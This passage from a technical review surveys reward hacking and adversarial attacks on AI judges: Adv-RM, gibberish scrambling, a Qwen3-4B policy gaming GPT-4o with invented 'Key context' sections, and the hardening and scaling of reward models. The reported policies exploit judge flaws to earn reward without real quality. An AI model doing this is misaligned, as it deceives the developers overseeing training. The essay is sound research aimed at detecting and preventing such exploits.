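Word substitution is the closest of these to a bounded perturbation. It fails under the strict criterion partly because of the test's design, since swapping a few synonyms into an ordinary response rarely makes the response terrible. The result shows that small edits don't reveal the judge's worst errors, but the judge may still be unstable under small edits.

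The ordinary policy in the table trained against the target's score for three times as long as was best, yet it mostly wrote good responses with minor quirks such as too much formatting. Adv-RM earns reward for making responses bad, while an ordinary policy gains nothing from low quality itself. Adv-RM therefore shows the failures that a deliberate attack can find, which are worse than those an ordinary policy usually reaches.

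Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three reward models that were among the best on RewardBench. Four annotators, who didn't know which method had produced which response, compared 50 pairs for each method:

| Target | Word substitution | Over-trained policy | Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 13% | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 18% | 18% | 79% |

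Language models were less reliable than people at recognizing the attacks. Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter target, possibly because they fooled it too. Each target had its own weakness. The Skywork model, for example, gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt. Attacks rarely transferred from one target to another, which suggests that they exploited bugs in individual models more than predictive features that all judges learn.

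To repair a reward model, the researchers added about 1,000 of the failures to its training data. They paired each one with an ordinary response that had scored above average, labelled the failure as the worse of the two, and retrained the model from scratch. No person checked these labels. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

In ordinary RLHF, policies trained against the repaired model kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against a conventional reward model. In the synthetic setting, the best quality a policy reached rose only slightly, so the main benefit was longer training before quality declined. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* also reports that policies trained against hardened reward models stayed closer to their starting point.

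Two rounds of Adv-RM tripled the computing time, from 224 to 672 GPU hours. Adding many more than 1,000 failures made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the failures were too similar. Adv-RM's search also misses any exploit that fools both reward models.

### Attacks on defended systems

A defence that stops one attacker may not stop the next. The best-known precedent comes from Go, where an adversary with no limit on how far it could depart from normal play beat KataGo in 97% of games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that its strategy, which depends on a group of stones forming a loop, worked even when KataGo used up to ten million search steps per move. One of the researchers learned to win with it unaided.

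In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. The final version usually beat the attackers from earlier rounds. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, beat it in 81% of games at a moderate search setting. The attackers could query the program's network but had no access to its gradients.

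Tseng and colleagues point out that Go has no fundamental tradeoff between accuracy and robustness, since a perfect player would have both. A highly capable system can therefore be exploitable without any such tradeoff. The result is also a reason for caution about Adv-RM, because the repaired reward models passed a test that used the same kind of attack as before.

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) used a different search to find failures in a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2. The search used no second reward model, no gradients from the target and no KL penalty. A language model writes a response, a fixed rule replaces each token (a word or part of a word) with another, and the target scores the resulting gibberish. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to write responses that score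 well once scrambled.

| Text scored | Average score | Beats GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% |
| Scrambled responses before training | −18.2 | 1.1% |
| Scrambled responses after training | 43.8 | 100% |

The target gave low scores to random gibberish, so a test with random text would have made it look safe. Some exploits depended on the whole sequence. With another scrambling rule, cutting responses from 2,048 to 1,792 tokens lowered the average score from above 30 to about 7.

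This is strong evidence that high average accuracy can hide failures, but weaker evidence about ordinary training. Scrambling starts the attacker from gibberish, while an ordinary policy starts with fluent text and gives gibberish almost no probability. Graded scores also helped the attacker, because it could climb from −18 to 44 through small improvements without having to sample a finished exploit at the start.

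### How a policy finds an exploit

A pass-or-fail verifier gives no credit for getting close to an exploit, so the policy has to produce one that works before training can reinforce it. Suppose an exploit has a probability of one in a million per response and each training step uses 512 responses. If that probability stays the same, the policy has only an 18% chance of producing the exploit at least once in 400 steps. By chance, one run could easily find the exploit while another run against the same verifier does not.

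Whether an exploit spreads after it appears depends on what else earns reward. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse this for a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, which they call hacks. Let $p$ be the share of responses that the verifier accepts and $q$ the share of accepted responses that are hacks. For correct answers, hacks and rejected responses, let $g_G$, $g_H$ and $g_N$ be the gradients of each group's log-probability, which point in the direction where a change to the policy's parameters increases it fastest. The difference $u = g_H - g_G$ then favours hacks over correct answers, and $v = g_G - g_N$ favours correct answers over rejected responses. If training follows the exact gradient, the log-odds of a hack among accepted responses, $z = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, change at the rate

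$$\dot z = p(1-p)\big(u^{\top}v + q\,\|u\|^2\big).$$

The first term in the brackets, *leakage*, is positive when learning to prefer correct answers to rejected ones also pushes the policy from correct answers towards hacks. The second term, *hack bias*, is never negative. It grows with $q$ because hacks contribute more to the gradient when they account for more of the reward.

In the simplest case, the policy has one adjustable number for each of the three groups. Leakage is then −1 and hack bias is $2q$, so hacks' share of the accepted responses grows only if it is already more than half. Otherwise correct answers displace them. This may be why the policy never learned to exploit general-verifier, which accepted many worthless answers in direct attacks. In a neural network, the groups share parameters, so the threshold can be higher or lower than half.

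Moya and colleagues ran a simulation with different starting values of $q$. With hacks at 10% of accepted responses, correctness rose throughout. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start.

They also tested a small language model on replacing digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending, so a policy could pass by copying the hint. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct. When they audited a quarter of the accepted responses and added a correction that steered training away from the hacks they found, 95.2% were correct.

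The audits supplied information that the verifier could not. The verifier would have given the same rewards if every answer it accepted were right, so the paper proves that no monitor can detect hacks from the training record alone. The experiment skips the stage in which a model discovers hacks, because the researchers had trained the model on a mixture containing 30% hacked responses before reinforcement learning began.

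The simplest case also shows why an exploit can seem to appear suddenly. Suppose an exploit with probability $p$ is the only response that passes. Then $p$ grows at the rate $2p^2(1-p)^2$. If $p$ starts out small, its first doubling takes about half the total time needed to reach 50%, so the training curve stays flat for a long time and then rises steeply.

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a real case of this kind. The study compared 16 training runs, one for each combination of four base models and four reward mixtures. In twelve of them, GPT-4o graded answers to HotpotQA questions and could see the reference answers. One run, which trained Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA alone, looked normal for about 400 steps. Then the share of answers that GPT-4o marked correct on SimpleQA, a separate set of factual questions, jumped from about 5% to about 95%. Nothing similar happened in the other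 runs.

The policy had learned to write long answers with headings, bullet points and invented "Key context" sections, but it had not learned more facts. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the policy's answers, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. Grading the same answers five times gave nearly the same result, so the judge's errors were consistent.

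To test whether the formatting was responsible, Su had GPT-4o add similar structure to other models' answers without changing their content, and their scores rose by 7 to 13 percentage points. The GPT-4o judge's bias toward this formatting would therefore have raised scores in other runs too, but only one policy learned to exploit it fully. A developer who had tried the judge in any one of the other eleven runs would have seen no sign of a problem. The held-out SimpleQA test would not have exposed it either, because the same judge graded that test.

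Su later switched to a five-line grading prompt and has seen no hacking in many runs since. That is encouraging, but when an exploit is this hard to find, runs without hacking are weak evidence that a judge has no exploits.

### Certifying the direction of an update

Some tools from research on bounded perturbations can still be useful if they bound something other than the change to a response. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) perturb the reward model's parameters rather than the text. They ask how much the reward model would have to change before training pushed a given response in the opposite direction.

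As in GRPO, that direction depends on whether the response scores above or below the average for its prompt. The difference is called the response's *advantage*. A reward model typically turns a response into a vector of features $h$ and calculates the score as $w^{\top}h + b$. The advantage of response $j$ is then $A_j = w^{\top}(h_j - \bar h)$, where $\bar h$ is the group's average feature vector. If the weights $w$ change by a vector of length $\tau$, the advantage changes by at most $\tau\,\|h_j - \bar h\|$. Its sign therefore can't flip as long as $\tau$ is smaller than

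$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j - \bar h\|}.$$

This *certified radius* is the counterpart of the distance within which a robust classifier's answer can't change. The training method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by $1 - \varepsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\varepsilon$ is a chosen radius and $\Delta_j$ is the response's certified radius. Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 0.5, but their features lie at distances of 1 and 10 from the average, so their certified radii are 0.5 and 0.05. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the response nearer the average keeps 80% of its advantage. The farther one gets a multiplier of −1, so training makes it less likely despite its high score.

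Ono and colleagues compared this with ordinary training on summaries and general instructions. The table shows how often a gold judge preferred the policy's response to a reference response:

| Task and policy | Before training | Ordinary training | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% |
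| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO added almost no computing time. It helped most when the reward model was small or had little training data, and made little difference when ordinary training already worked well. In the summary experiments with Pythia 1B, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses fell towards 50% under ordinary training but stayed around 60% with SignCert-PO. The KL penalty was still necessary, because quality collapsed under both methods when the penalty was very weak. Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings using the gold judge's verdicts, which developers don't have in practice.

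The certificate covers only changes to the final weights $w$, but it predicted fairly well which signs would survive random changes to the whole reward model, with a rank correlation of 0.72. A stable sign can still be wrong. If the reward model gives an exploit a very high score, the exploit's advantage can be large enough to have a wide certified radius, and training will reinforce the exploit almost as strongly as before.

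## Does making a judge robust cost it accuracy?

A training method that checks the direction of each update leaves the judge's exploits in place. Removing them requires changing the judge itself, which the image results suggest could make it worse at ranking ordinary responses. On text judges, the measured changes in accuracy have been small, and some were gains. For instance, the repair by Bukharin and colleagues raised a reward model's RewardBench score from 83.3 to 84.0. However, most hardened judges are still easy to fool, and making them more robust may still reduce their accuracy.

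### An early test on a text classifier

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) made a classifier more robust to attack. A language model proposed the next sentence of a story, and the classifier had to reject it if it introduced an injury. Attackers could write any text, however different from an ordinary story.

In the first round, contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier missed. GPT-3 then paraphrased them to produce more examples. In the third round, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier, replacing some of the ordinary examples with the new ones to keep the training set the same size.

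Contractors with the tool took 13 minutes on average to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without the tool, they took 20 and 44 minutes. The remaining failures also fooled the earlier classifiers nearly as often, so most were old weaknesses that hardening hadn't removed rather than new ones it had created.

Accuracy on ordinary text hardly changed. Of 2,447 injuries in a test set of about 100,000 story excerpts, the original and final classifiers each missed two. The original classifier wrongly rejected 25.5% of the harmless excerpts, and the final one 24.5%. These rejection rates are precise, but two misses are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so the miss rate could have doubled without being detected.

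### Training reward models against several attacks

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin tested reward models more broadly. They attacked 3-billion-parameter models in four ways. Three of the attacks edit a rejected response until it outscores the preferred one:

- Character and word edits insert, delete, duplicate or swap characters and words.
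- Gradient-guided swaps replace tokens with others that the reward model's gradients suggest will raise the score.
- Natural-looking swaps use replacements that a separate language model finds plausible in context.

The fourth attack inserts an unrelated sentence into a preferred response and succeeds if the score rises at all. The editing attacks tried 256 candidates per step for up to 512 steps, starting from 100 prompts on which every model in the comparison had ranked the responses correctly.

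To harden a reward model $R$, the researchers altered each training response $y$ to get a new version $y'$ and added a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$w \cdot \max\{0,\; R(x,y') - R(x,y)\}^2$$

The weight $w$ sets the strength of the training. The penalty applies only when the alteration raises the score. Tamber and colleagues used the penalty with character and word edits, gradient-guided swaps, and inserted sentences. They also tried a fourth method, closer to adversarial training on images, that shifts the token vectors by a bounded amount in the direction that most increases the loss. Their combined training used all four methods but left out a fifth, which taught the model to score paraphrases alike, because it added little robustness.

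The table compares an ordinary reward model with two others, one given combined training at medium strength and one given strong training against gradient-guided swaps alone.

| | Ordinary | Combined | Strong, gradient-guided only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character and word edits succeed | 93.3% | 62.7% | 30.3% |
| Gradient-guided swaps succeed | 95.3% | 64.7% | 42.0% |
| Natural-looking swaps succeed | 99.3% | 97.0% | 89.7% |
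| Inserted sentence raises score | 2.33% | 0.03% | 1.04% |
| Accuracy, RewardBench 2 | 65.3 | 65.1 | 64.6 |
| Accuracy, PPE human preferences | 61.3 | 60.7 | 61.1 |
| Average accuracy | 63.3 | 62.9 | 62.8 |
| Loss on ordinary pairs | 0.184 | 0.177 | 0.179 |

Combined training lowered average accuracy by 0.4 points but improved the clean loss (the loss on ordinary pairs). Accuracy and loss can disagree because loss also depends on how confident the model is. Accuracy also did not fall steadily as robustness rose. Strong training against character and word edits cut their success rate to 29.7%, yet average accuracy was 63.6, slightly above the ordinary model's.

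Tamber and colleagues chose the training strengths in a way that makes a drop in accuracy harder to find. For each method, they aimed to set the medium strength where the clean loss was lowest, and they also required the weak and strong settings to have lower clean loss than the ordinary model. This is a sensible way to build a good judge, but it excludes the settings most likely to reduce accuracy.

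The strongest training with shifted token vectors raised the average search quality of one of their retrievers, models that find passages relevant to a query, from 57.0 to 57.3 across twelve test sets. That average hid a large drop on one of the sets, Natural Questions, where quality fell from 51.6 to 42.5.

The researchers tested whether hardening improves training by using 8-billion-parameter reward models to train policies of the same size. Average accuracy was 66.9 for the ordinary judge, 67.8 for the one with medium combined training and 67.1 for the one with strong. When Gemini 3 Flash compared the policies' responses to 1,774 prompts, those trained with hardened judges won by small but statistically significant margins, ranging from 46.3% wins and 42.6% losses to 45.8% wins and 38.9% losses. The significance tests account for variation among prompts but not among training runs.

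The judge with medium hardening had the lowest clean loss, at 0.154, followed by the ordinary judge at 0.157 and the strongly hardened judge at 0.158. The policies from the medium and strong settings still did about equally well. Robustness may have made up for the strongly hardened judge's slightly worse fit to ordinary pairs, but these differences are too small to establish that.

### Repairing particular failures

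Two other projects looked for a judge's existing failures and corrected them. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) used the reward model to guide the search. Their method, REFORM, starts with a policy trained to write good responses. At each step the policy proposes several likely next tokens, and the search favours the one the reward model scores lowest. This should produce a good response with an undeservedly low score. The reverse search starts with a policy trained on flipped preferences and looks for bad responses with high scores.

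The researchers did this for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model predicted best, since earlier work suggested these pairs have the most influence. They kept the variants that reversed the reward model's ranking, added them to the training data with the correct ranking, and retrained the model from scratch. No person checked the new labels.

On average, the retrained judges lost less accuracy when the test responses were padded, repetitive or misspelled, though they did slightly worse when harmful words were in capitals. On unaltered pairs, accuracy fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and from 68.75% to 67.01% on BeaverTails, a safety dataset. Each test used only 512 pairs, so these drops are about three and nine pairs. Policies trained with the retrained judges were about as good as those trained with the original judges, or slightly better.

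*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) repaired reward models without retraining them. The study built RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 response pairs covering 13 kinds of misleading response. For the legal questions that make up most of the set, lawyers wrote or revised good answers, and a language model rewrote each one to contain a single fault, such as an invented court case or a missing caveat. The faulty answer had almost the same length and structure as the good one. Eight public reward models scored the good response higher in 68% to 84% of the test pairs, but one model did so in only 21% of pairs where the fault was a missing caveat.

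The repair changes only the final weights $w$ in the score $w^{\top}h$. For each kind of fault to be fixed, Liu and colleagues took the pairs that the model had ranked wrongly and averaged the difference between the feature vectors $h$ of the faulty and good responses. If $P$ projects onto the directions found this way, the edited weights are

$$w_{\mathrm{new}} = w - \alpha P w.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the score no longer depends on those directions. Above 1, the edited judge penalizes what it used to reward. The chosen values ranged from 1.10 to 2.50.

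The table gives the average accuracy of the eight models, calculated from their individual results. It also includes the better of two versions that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on a mix of ordinary pairs and RewardHackBench pairs. RM-Bench Hard is a separate benchmark in which the wrong answers are presented more elaborately than the correct ones.

| Judge | Faults chosen for repair | Other faults | RM-Bench Hard |
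|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.3% | 79.9% | 56.4% |
| Fine-tuned | 69.6% | 82.1% | 57.0% |
| Edited | 86.2% | 80.9% | 61.7% |

Fine-tuning fixed fewer of the chosen faults, but it improved accuracy on the other faults for all eight models. Editing fixed many more and lowered accuracy on the other faults for three models, by between 0.4 and 1.9 points. (The paper's text gives somewhat smaller average gains and states that no model got worse on the other faults, which its own table of results contradicts.)

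The effects on single subjects were larger. Editing one 3-billion-parameter model raised its accuracy on the chat questions in RM-Bench Hard from 32% to 64%, but lowered its accuracy in mathematics from 36% to 29%. When Liu and colleagues increased $\alpha$ further, accuracy eventually fell on one benchmark or the other. This is the closest result to a tradeoff in these experiments, because $\alpha$ controls both how much of the exploit the edit removes and how much other information it removes too.

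RM-Bench Hard is also a favorable test for the edit. The removed directions overlap with a general preference for polished, detailed writing, which favors the wrong answer on these pairs. A test in which the better answer is also the more polished one would be more likely to show a loss of accuracy. Liu and colleagues chose $\alpha$ partly by its effect on RM-Bench, and they didn't train any policies with the edited judges.

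### Why the cost looks smaller than in images

Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Tsipras and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier by nearly 13 points, compared with a point or two at most for these reward models. One reason is that the reward models gained less robustness. The image classifier's accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 42%, whereas 97% of the natural-looking swaps still fooled Tamber and colleagues' judge after combined training.

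Testing with weak attacks can overstate how much robustness hardening adds. In Tamber and colleagues' attacks on a retriever, hardening cut the success rate of character and word edits from 72% to 9% with a short search, but only from nearly 100% to 78% with a longer one.

The 97% may overstate the judge's weakness, though, because hundreds of edits can change the quality of a response. In one published example, the edits turned the end of a harmful guide into a warning that such content is illegal, so a judge that scored the edited text higher wouldn't necessarily be wrong.

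Another reason is that many of the failures found so far are bugs rather than predictive features. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a policy that learned to answer with only an opening phrase such as "Solution", which its judge accepted. No correct answer consists of only such a phrase, so a judge can reject these answers without losing accuracy. Removing the question from the judge's prompt also made the phrases much less effective, without retraining.

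A perfect judge would also avoid the penalty that Tamber and colleagues used, because random typos and unrelated sentences almost never improve a response. Training on these changes can even improve ordinary accuracy by discouraging the judge from relying on accidental patterns. Most of these experiments barely test the harder case, a judge's preference for length or polish, which often matches the annotators' choices.

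Finally, the benchmarks are too small to detect a modest loss of accuracy. Suppose two judges disagree about which response is better on 10% of the test pairs. A researcher would need about 31,000 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a percentage point in their accuracy. With 512 pairs, the difference would have to be about 4 points for the same chance of detection. Most of the results above are consistent with either no loss of accuracy or a loss of one or two points.

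### What would reveal a real tradeoff

A clearer experiment would train a series of judges from the same base model on the same amount of data, varying only the strength of the hardening. It would include settings strong enough to reduce clean accuracy instead of discarding them. Control judges would train on extra ordinary examples in place of the adversarial ones, because more data can improve a judge by itself. Each judge would have to be tested against new attacks adapted to it.

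If there is a real tradeoff, clean accuracy should fall steadily as resistance to new attacks rises, and the fall should be larger than the variation between repeated training runs. The fall should also remain after the training method is better tuned, since otherwise the method could be the cause.

Researchers could locate the lost accuracy by separating test pairs in which the better response is also the longer or more polished one from those in which it is not. If hardening works by reducing the judge's reliance on style, accuracy should fall on the first group and rise on the second. The net effect would depend on how common each group is, so the same judge could lose accuracy on one benchmark and gain it on another. A fall on both groups would suggest that hardening had damaged the judge's ability to assess content.

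Experts should also check the pairs on which the ordinary and hardened judges disagree. The hardened judge may appear less accurate only because it no longer repeats the annotators' mistakes.

### The cost of a stricter judge

Developers can also block exploits by raising the passing score or adding tests. These changes reduce false acceptances but increase false rejections, even if the judge gets no better at telling good responses from bad ones. Overall accuracy can rise, fall or stay the same, so it is a poor measure of the increase in false rejections.

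How much false rejections matter depends on how the judge is used. Ziegler and colleagues set their filter to reject any sentence with an injury score above about 0.2%, and it rejected more than half of the story generator's proposed sentences. Yet people preferred the filtered sentences to unfiltered ones 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. After a rejection, the generator could write another sentence, and stories have many good continuations. The researchers leave open whether such strict thresholds would work as well on other tasks.

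In reinforcement learning, a false rejection withholds reward from a good response. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers the false acceptance rate from 10% to 2% but raises the false rejection rate from 10% to 30%. If the errors are random, the learning signal shrinks from 80% to 68% of its full strength. The stricter threshold is worth this loss only if the policy could have learned to trigger the false acceptances.

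*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* supports this distinction. Its policies explained access-control decisions by citing the facts behind them, and a program calculated exactly how good each explanation was. One generous verifier checked only that the cited facts were sufficient, so the policy padded its explanations with irrelevant facts. The verifier's score reached 0.940 while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score raised quality to 0.871. Verifiers that scored too low weakened learning but weren't exploited. For the same amount of ranking error, generous verifiers did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low. Generous verifiers were also more harmful in further runs, but those results were too uncertain to confirm the ratio.

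The evidence is mixed on whether random false rejections or random false acceptances do more harm. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on code in which the two kinds of error weakened the learning signal equally. The policy scored 20.8 without errors, 16.0 when most errors were false rejections, and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. Another study, on school mathematics, found false rejections more harmful.

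False rejections can be common. In one audit from Gupta and Joshi's review, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. Repairing such errors during training raised the policy's final score from 51.8 to 54.5. Adding tests can also cause false rejections. When language models wrote extra tests to catch bad code, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected even the reference solution.

The loss of accuracy can fall mostly on hard problems, where the policy has few correct answers to learn from. One verifier in the review rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems but 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter. Suppose a policy solves a hard problem 5% of the time and writes eight answers per training step. Without false rejections, it has a 34% chance of earning a reward for at least one correct answer. If the verifier rejects 49% of correct answers, the chance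 drops to 19%. A developer who makes a verifier stricter should therefore measure its false rejections on hard problems separately, because an average over all problems would greatly understate them.

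## Do larger models and more data shrink the tradeoff?

A stricter threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. A larger judge, or one trained on more data, might make fewer errors of both kinds. Scale usually raises accuracy on clean inputs, but it may or may not make a judge harder to fool with a given attack. Even a judge that resists the attack could fall behind a policy that is scaled up at the same time.

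### Robust classifiers need more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, constructed a task in which one training example is enough for high clean accuracy but not for robustness. Each input $x$ has $d$ features and a label $y = \pm 1$. The two classes are normal distributions centred on $\theta$ and $-\theta$. The learner doesn't know $\theta$, so it averages the training examples after multiplying each by its label:

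$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\theta,\, \sigma^2 I), \qquad \hat w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i$$

It then classifies a new input by the sign of $\hat w^{\top} x$.

Suppose there are a million features, each with a mean of $+1$ or $-1$ and a standard deviation of 16. A classifier built from one example gets more than 99.99% of ordinary inputs right, because the weak evidence from each feature adds up. But its weights are mostly noise, so an attacker can lower its accuracy to almost zero by shifting every feature by 0.25 against those weights. With 20 examples, enough of the noise cancels out that the classifier is almost perfect even under this attack.

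Schmidt and colleagues let the noise grow in proportion to $d^{1/4}$, so that one example remains enough for 99% clean accuracy. The number of examples needed for robustness against shifts of up to $\varepsilon$ then lies between

$$c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d} \quad\text{and}\quad c'\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d},$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are constants. With fewer examples than the lower limit, no learning method does noticeably better than chance under attack. A classifier that knew $\theta$ would be both accurate and robust, so the only obstacle here is a shortage of data.

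The shortage depends on the kind of data. In a second task, every feature is $+1$ or $-1$, and a classifier can undo a small attack by rounding each feature to the nearer value, so one training example is again enough. Images in MNIST are nearly black and white, which may explain why researchers made progress on MNIST first. A judge that strips the formatting from a response before scoring it does something similar, but this only stops exploits that consist of formatting.

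Much of the extra data can be unlabelled, because a classifier can learn to give the same answer for an image and its slightly altered copies without knowing the right answer. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) proved that, for the same task, the labels that suffice for ordinary accuracy also suffice for robustness if the learner has enough unlabelled examples. They then used robust self-training, the method that recovered some of the lost accuracy in Raghunathan and colleagues' experiments. On SVHN, adding 531,000 images without their labels helped almost as much as adding them with labels (within one percentage point).

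Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and reached 89.7% clean and 62.5% robust accuracy, compared with 84.9% and 55.4% for the earlier TRADES classifier. Ordinary self-training on the same images, without adversarial examples, gave 96.4% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy, so the extra data did not improve robustness on its own.

Developers can easily generate unlabelled responses for a judge, but they can't assume a small edit leaves a response's quality unchanged. Irrelevant examples also increase the amount of data needed. In the theoretical task, if only a tenth of the unlabelled collection is relevant, the learner needs ten times more relevant examples than if the whole collection were relevant, and therefore a hundred times more examples in total.

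Prach and Lampert constructed a robust rule that is practically impossible to learn, but they also prove that a robust classifier can always be learned from enough data if one exists. The guarantee requires $37\lceil 1/\delta\rceil^d$ examples for $d$ features between 0 and 1, where $\delta$ is the size of the changes that the ideal classifier withstands. With ten features and $\delta = 0.1$, that is 370 billion examples. Real images are easier than this worst case, and adding training images reliably raised robust accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

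### Model size and smoothness

A robust classifier's output should change little when its input does. The *Lipschitz constant* $L$ of a function measures this as the largest change in output per unit of change in input. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that a small model can't fit noisy data with a small Lipschitz constant. For $n$ examples with $d$ dimensions and a model with $p$ parameters,

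$$L \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the labels, and $\epsilon$ is how far the training error falls below that noise. About $n$ parameters are enough to fit the labels somehow, but fitting them with a constant $L$ takes about $nd$.

The proof works by counting functions. On the high-dimensional data that Bubeck and Sellke assume, the outputs of a smooth function nearly always lie close to their average. So the chance that one fixed function matches $n$ random labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent only about $e^{p}$ meaningfully different functions, again ignoring logarithms. If $p$ is below about $nd/L^2$, probably none of them fits the labels.

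For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a good robust model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robustly trained networks at the time had 100 million to 1 billion. They call this reasoning highly speculative, partly because it depends on a guess about how many dimensions the images effectively have. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) proves versions of the law under weaker assumptions, including one for training examples that are not independent.

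The law is unlikely to explain why reward models are fragile. If it applied to text, a reward model with 8 billion parameters and a million training comparisons would have enough parameters for data with about 8,000 effective dimensions. Yet gibberish fooled an 8-billion-parameter model that ranked first on RewardBench 2. Enough parameters make a smooth fit possible, but training may not produce one. The law also applies only to models that fit their training labels more closely than the noise warrants, so a developer can avoid its parameter requirement by stopping training earlier.

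Bubeck and Sellke left open how smoothness on the training data relates to robust accuracy on new data. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this question. If a smooth model fits noisy labels too closely, its loss under attack is low on the training examples but can't fall below the noise level on new ones. A large, smooth reward model that memorizes its annotators' disagreements could therefore look much more robust on its training data than it is on new data.

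### How far scaling has taken image classifiers

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how adversarial training improves with scale. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on images from generative models, then fitted the loss with

$$\mathcal{L}(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

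where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of images. The first two terms shrink with scale, while $E$ remains. Better synthetic images lower the loss by changing $B$ and $E$.

"Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies" reports that its best network, trained on 300 million synthetic images, reached 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the best ordinary classifiers had nearly 100% clean accuracy. The paper's fitted curves predict that robust accuracy would plateau near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, up to a billion times as many as the paper's largest training run.

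In a small test, people also scored only about 90% on the attacked images, because about a tenth of the images no longer matched their original labels. The predicted plateau is therefore partly due to a flaw in the benchmark, but that flaw doesn't explain the gap between 74% and 90%.

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) soon raised the record from 73.71% to 75.28% without further scaling, by suppressing small variations in the internal features of an adversarially trained network. *VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, still lists the resulting network as the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier, although the leaderboard it draws on has no entries after 2024.

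Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy less than it did when Tsipras and colleagues' classifier lost nearly 13 points. Amini and colleagues' classifier has 93.6% clean accuracy, 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier of any design, and its robust accuracy is far higher than the earlier classifier's. Larger networks and more data contributed to this progress, but so did better training methods.

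On harder datasets, robust classifiers still have much lower clean accuracy. The ten most robust classifiers average 13 points less than the best ordinary one on ImageNet, and 21 points less on CIFAR-100. Not all of the difference is due to robustness, because the ordinary classifiers also include better architectures.

### Attack and defence budgets for language models

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) ran similar experiments on language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most were classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam. Two tasks, Helpful and Harmless, used the kind of preference comparisons that reward models are trained on. The main attack, GCG, uses the model's gradients to choose ten tokens to add to the end of an input.

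Before adversarial training, size had an inconsistent effect on robustness. On film reviews, the attack nearly always fooled the smallest Pythia model but fooled the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Among the Qwen2.5 models, clean accuracy on Helpful rose from 67% for the smallest to 71% for the largest, but robustness did not obviously improve.

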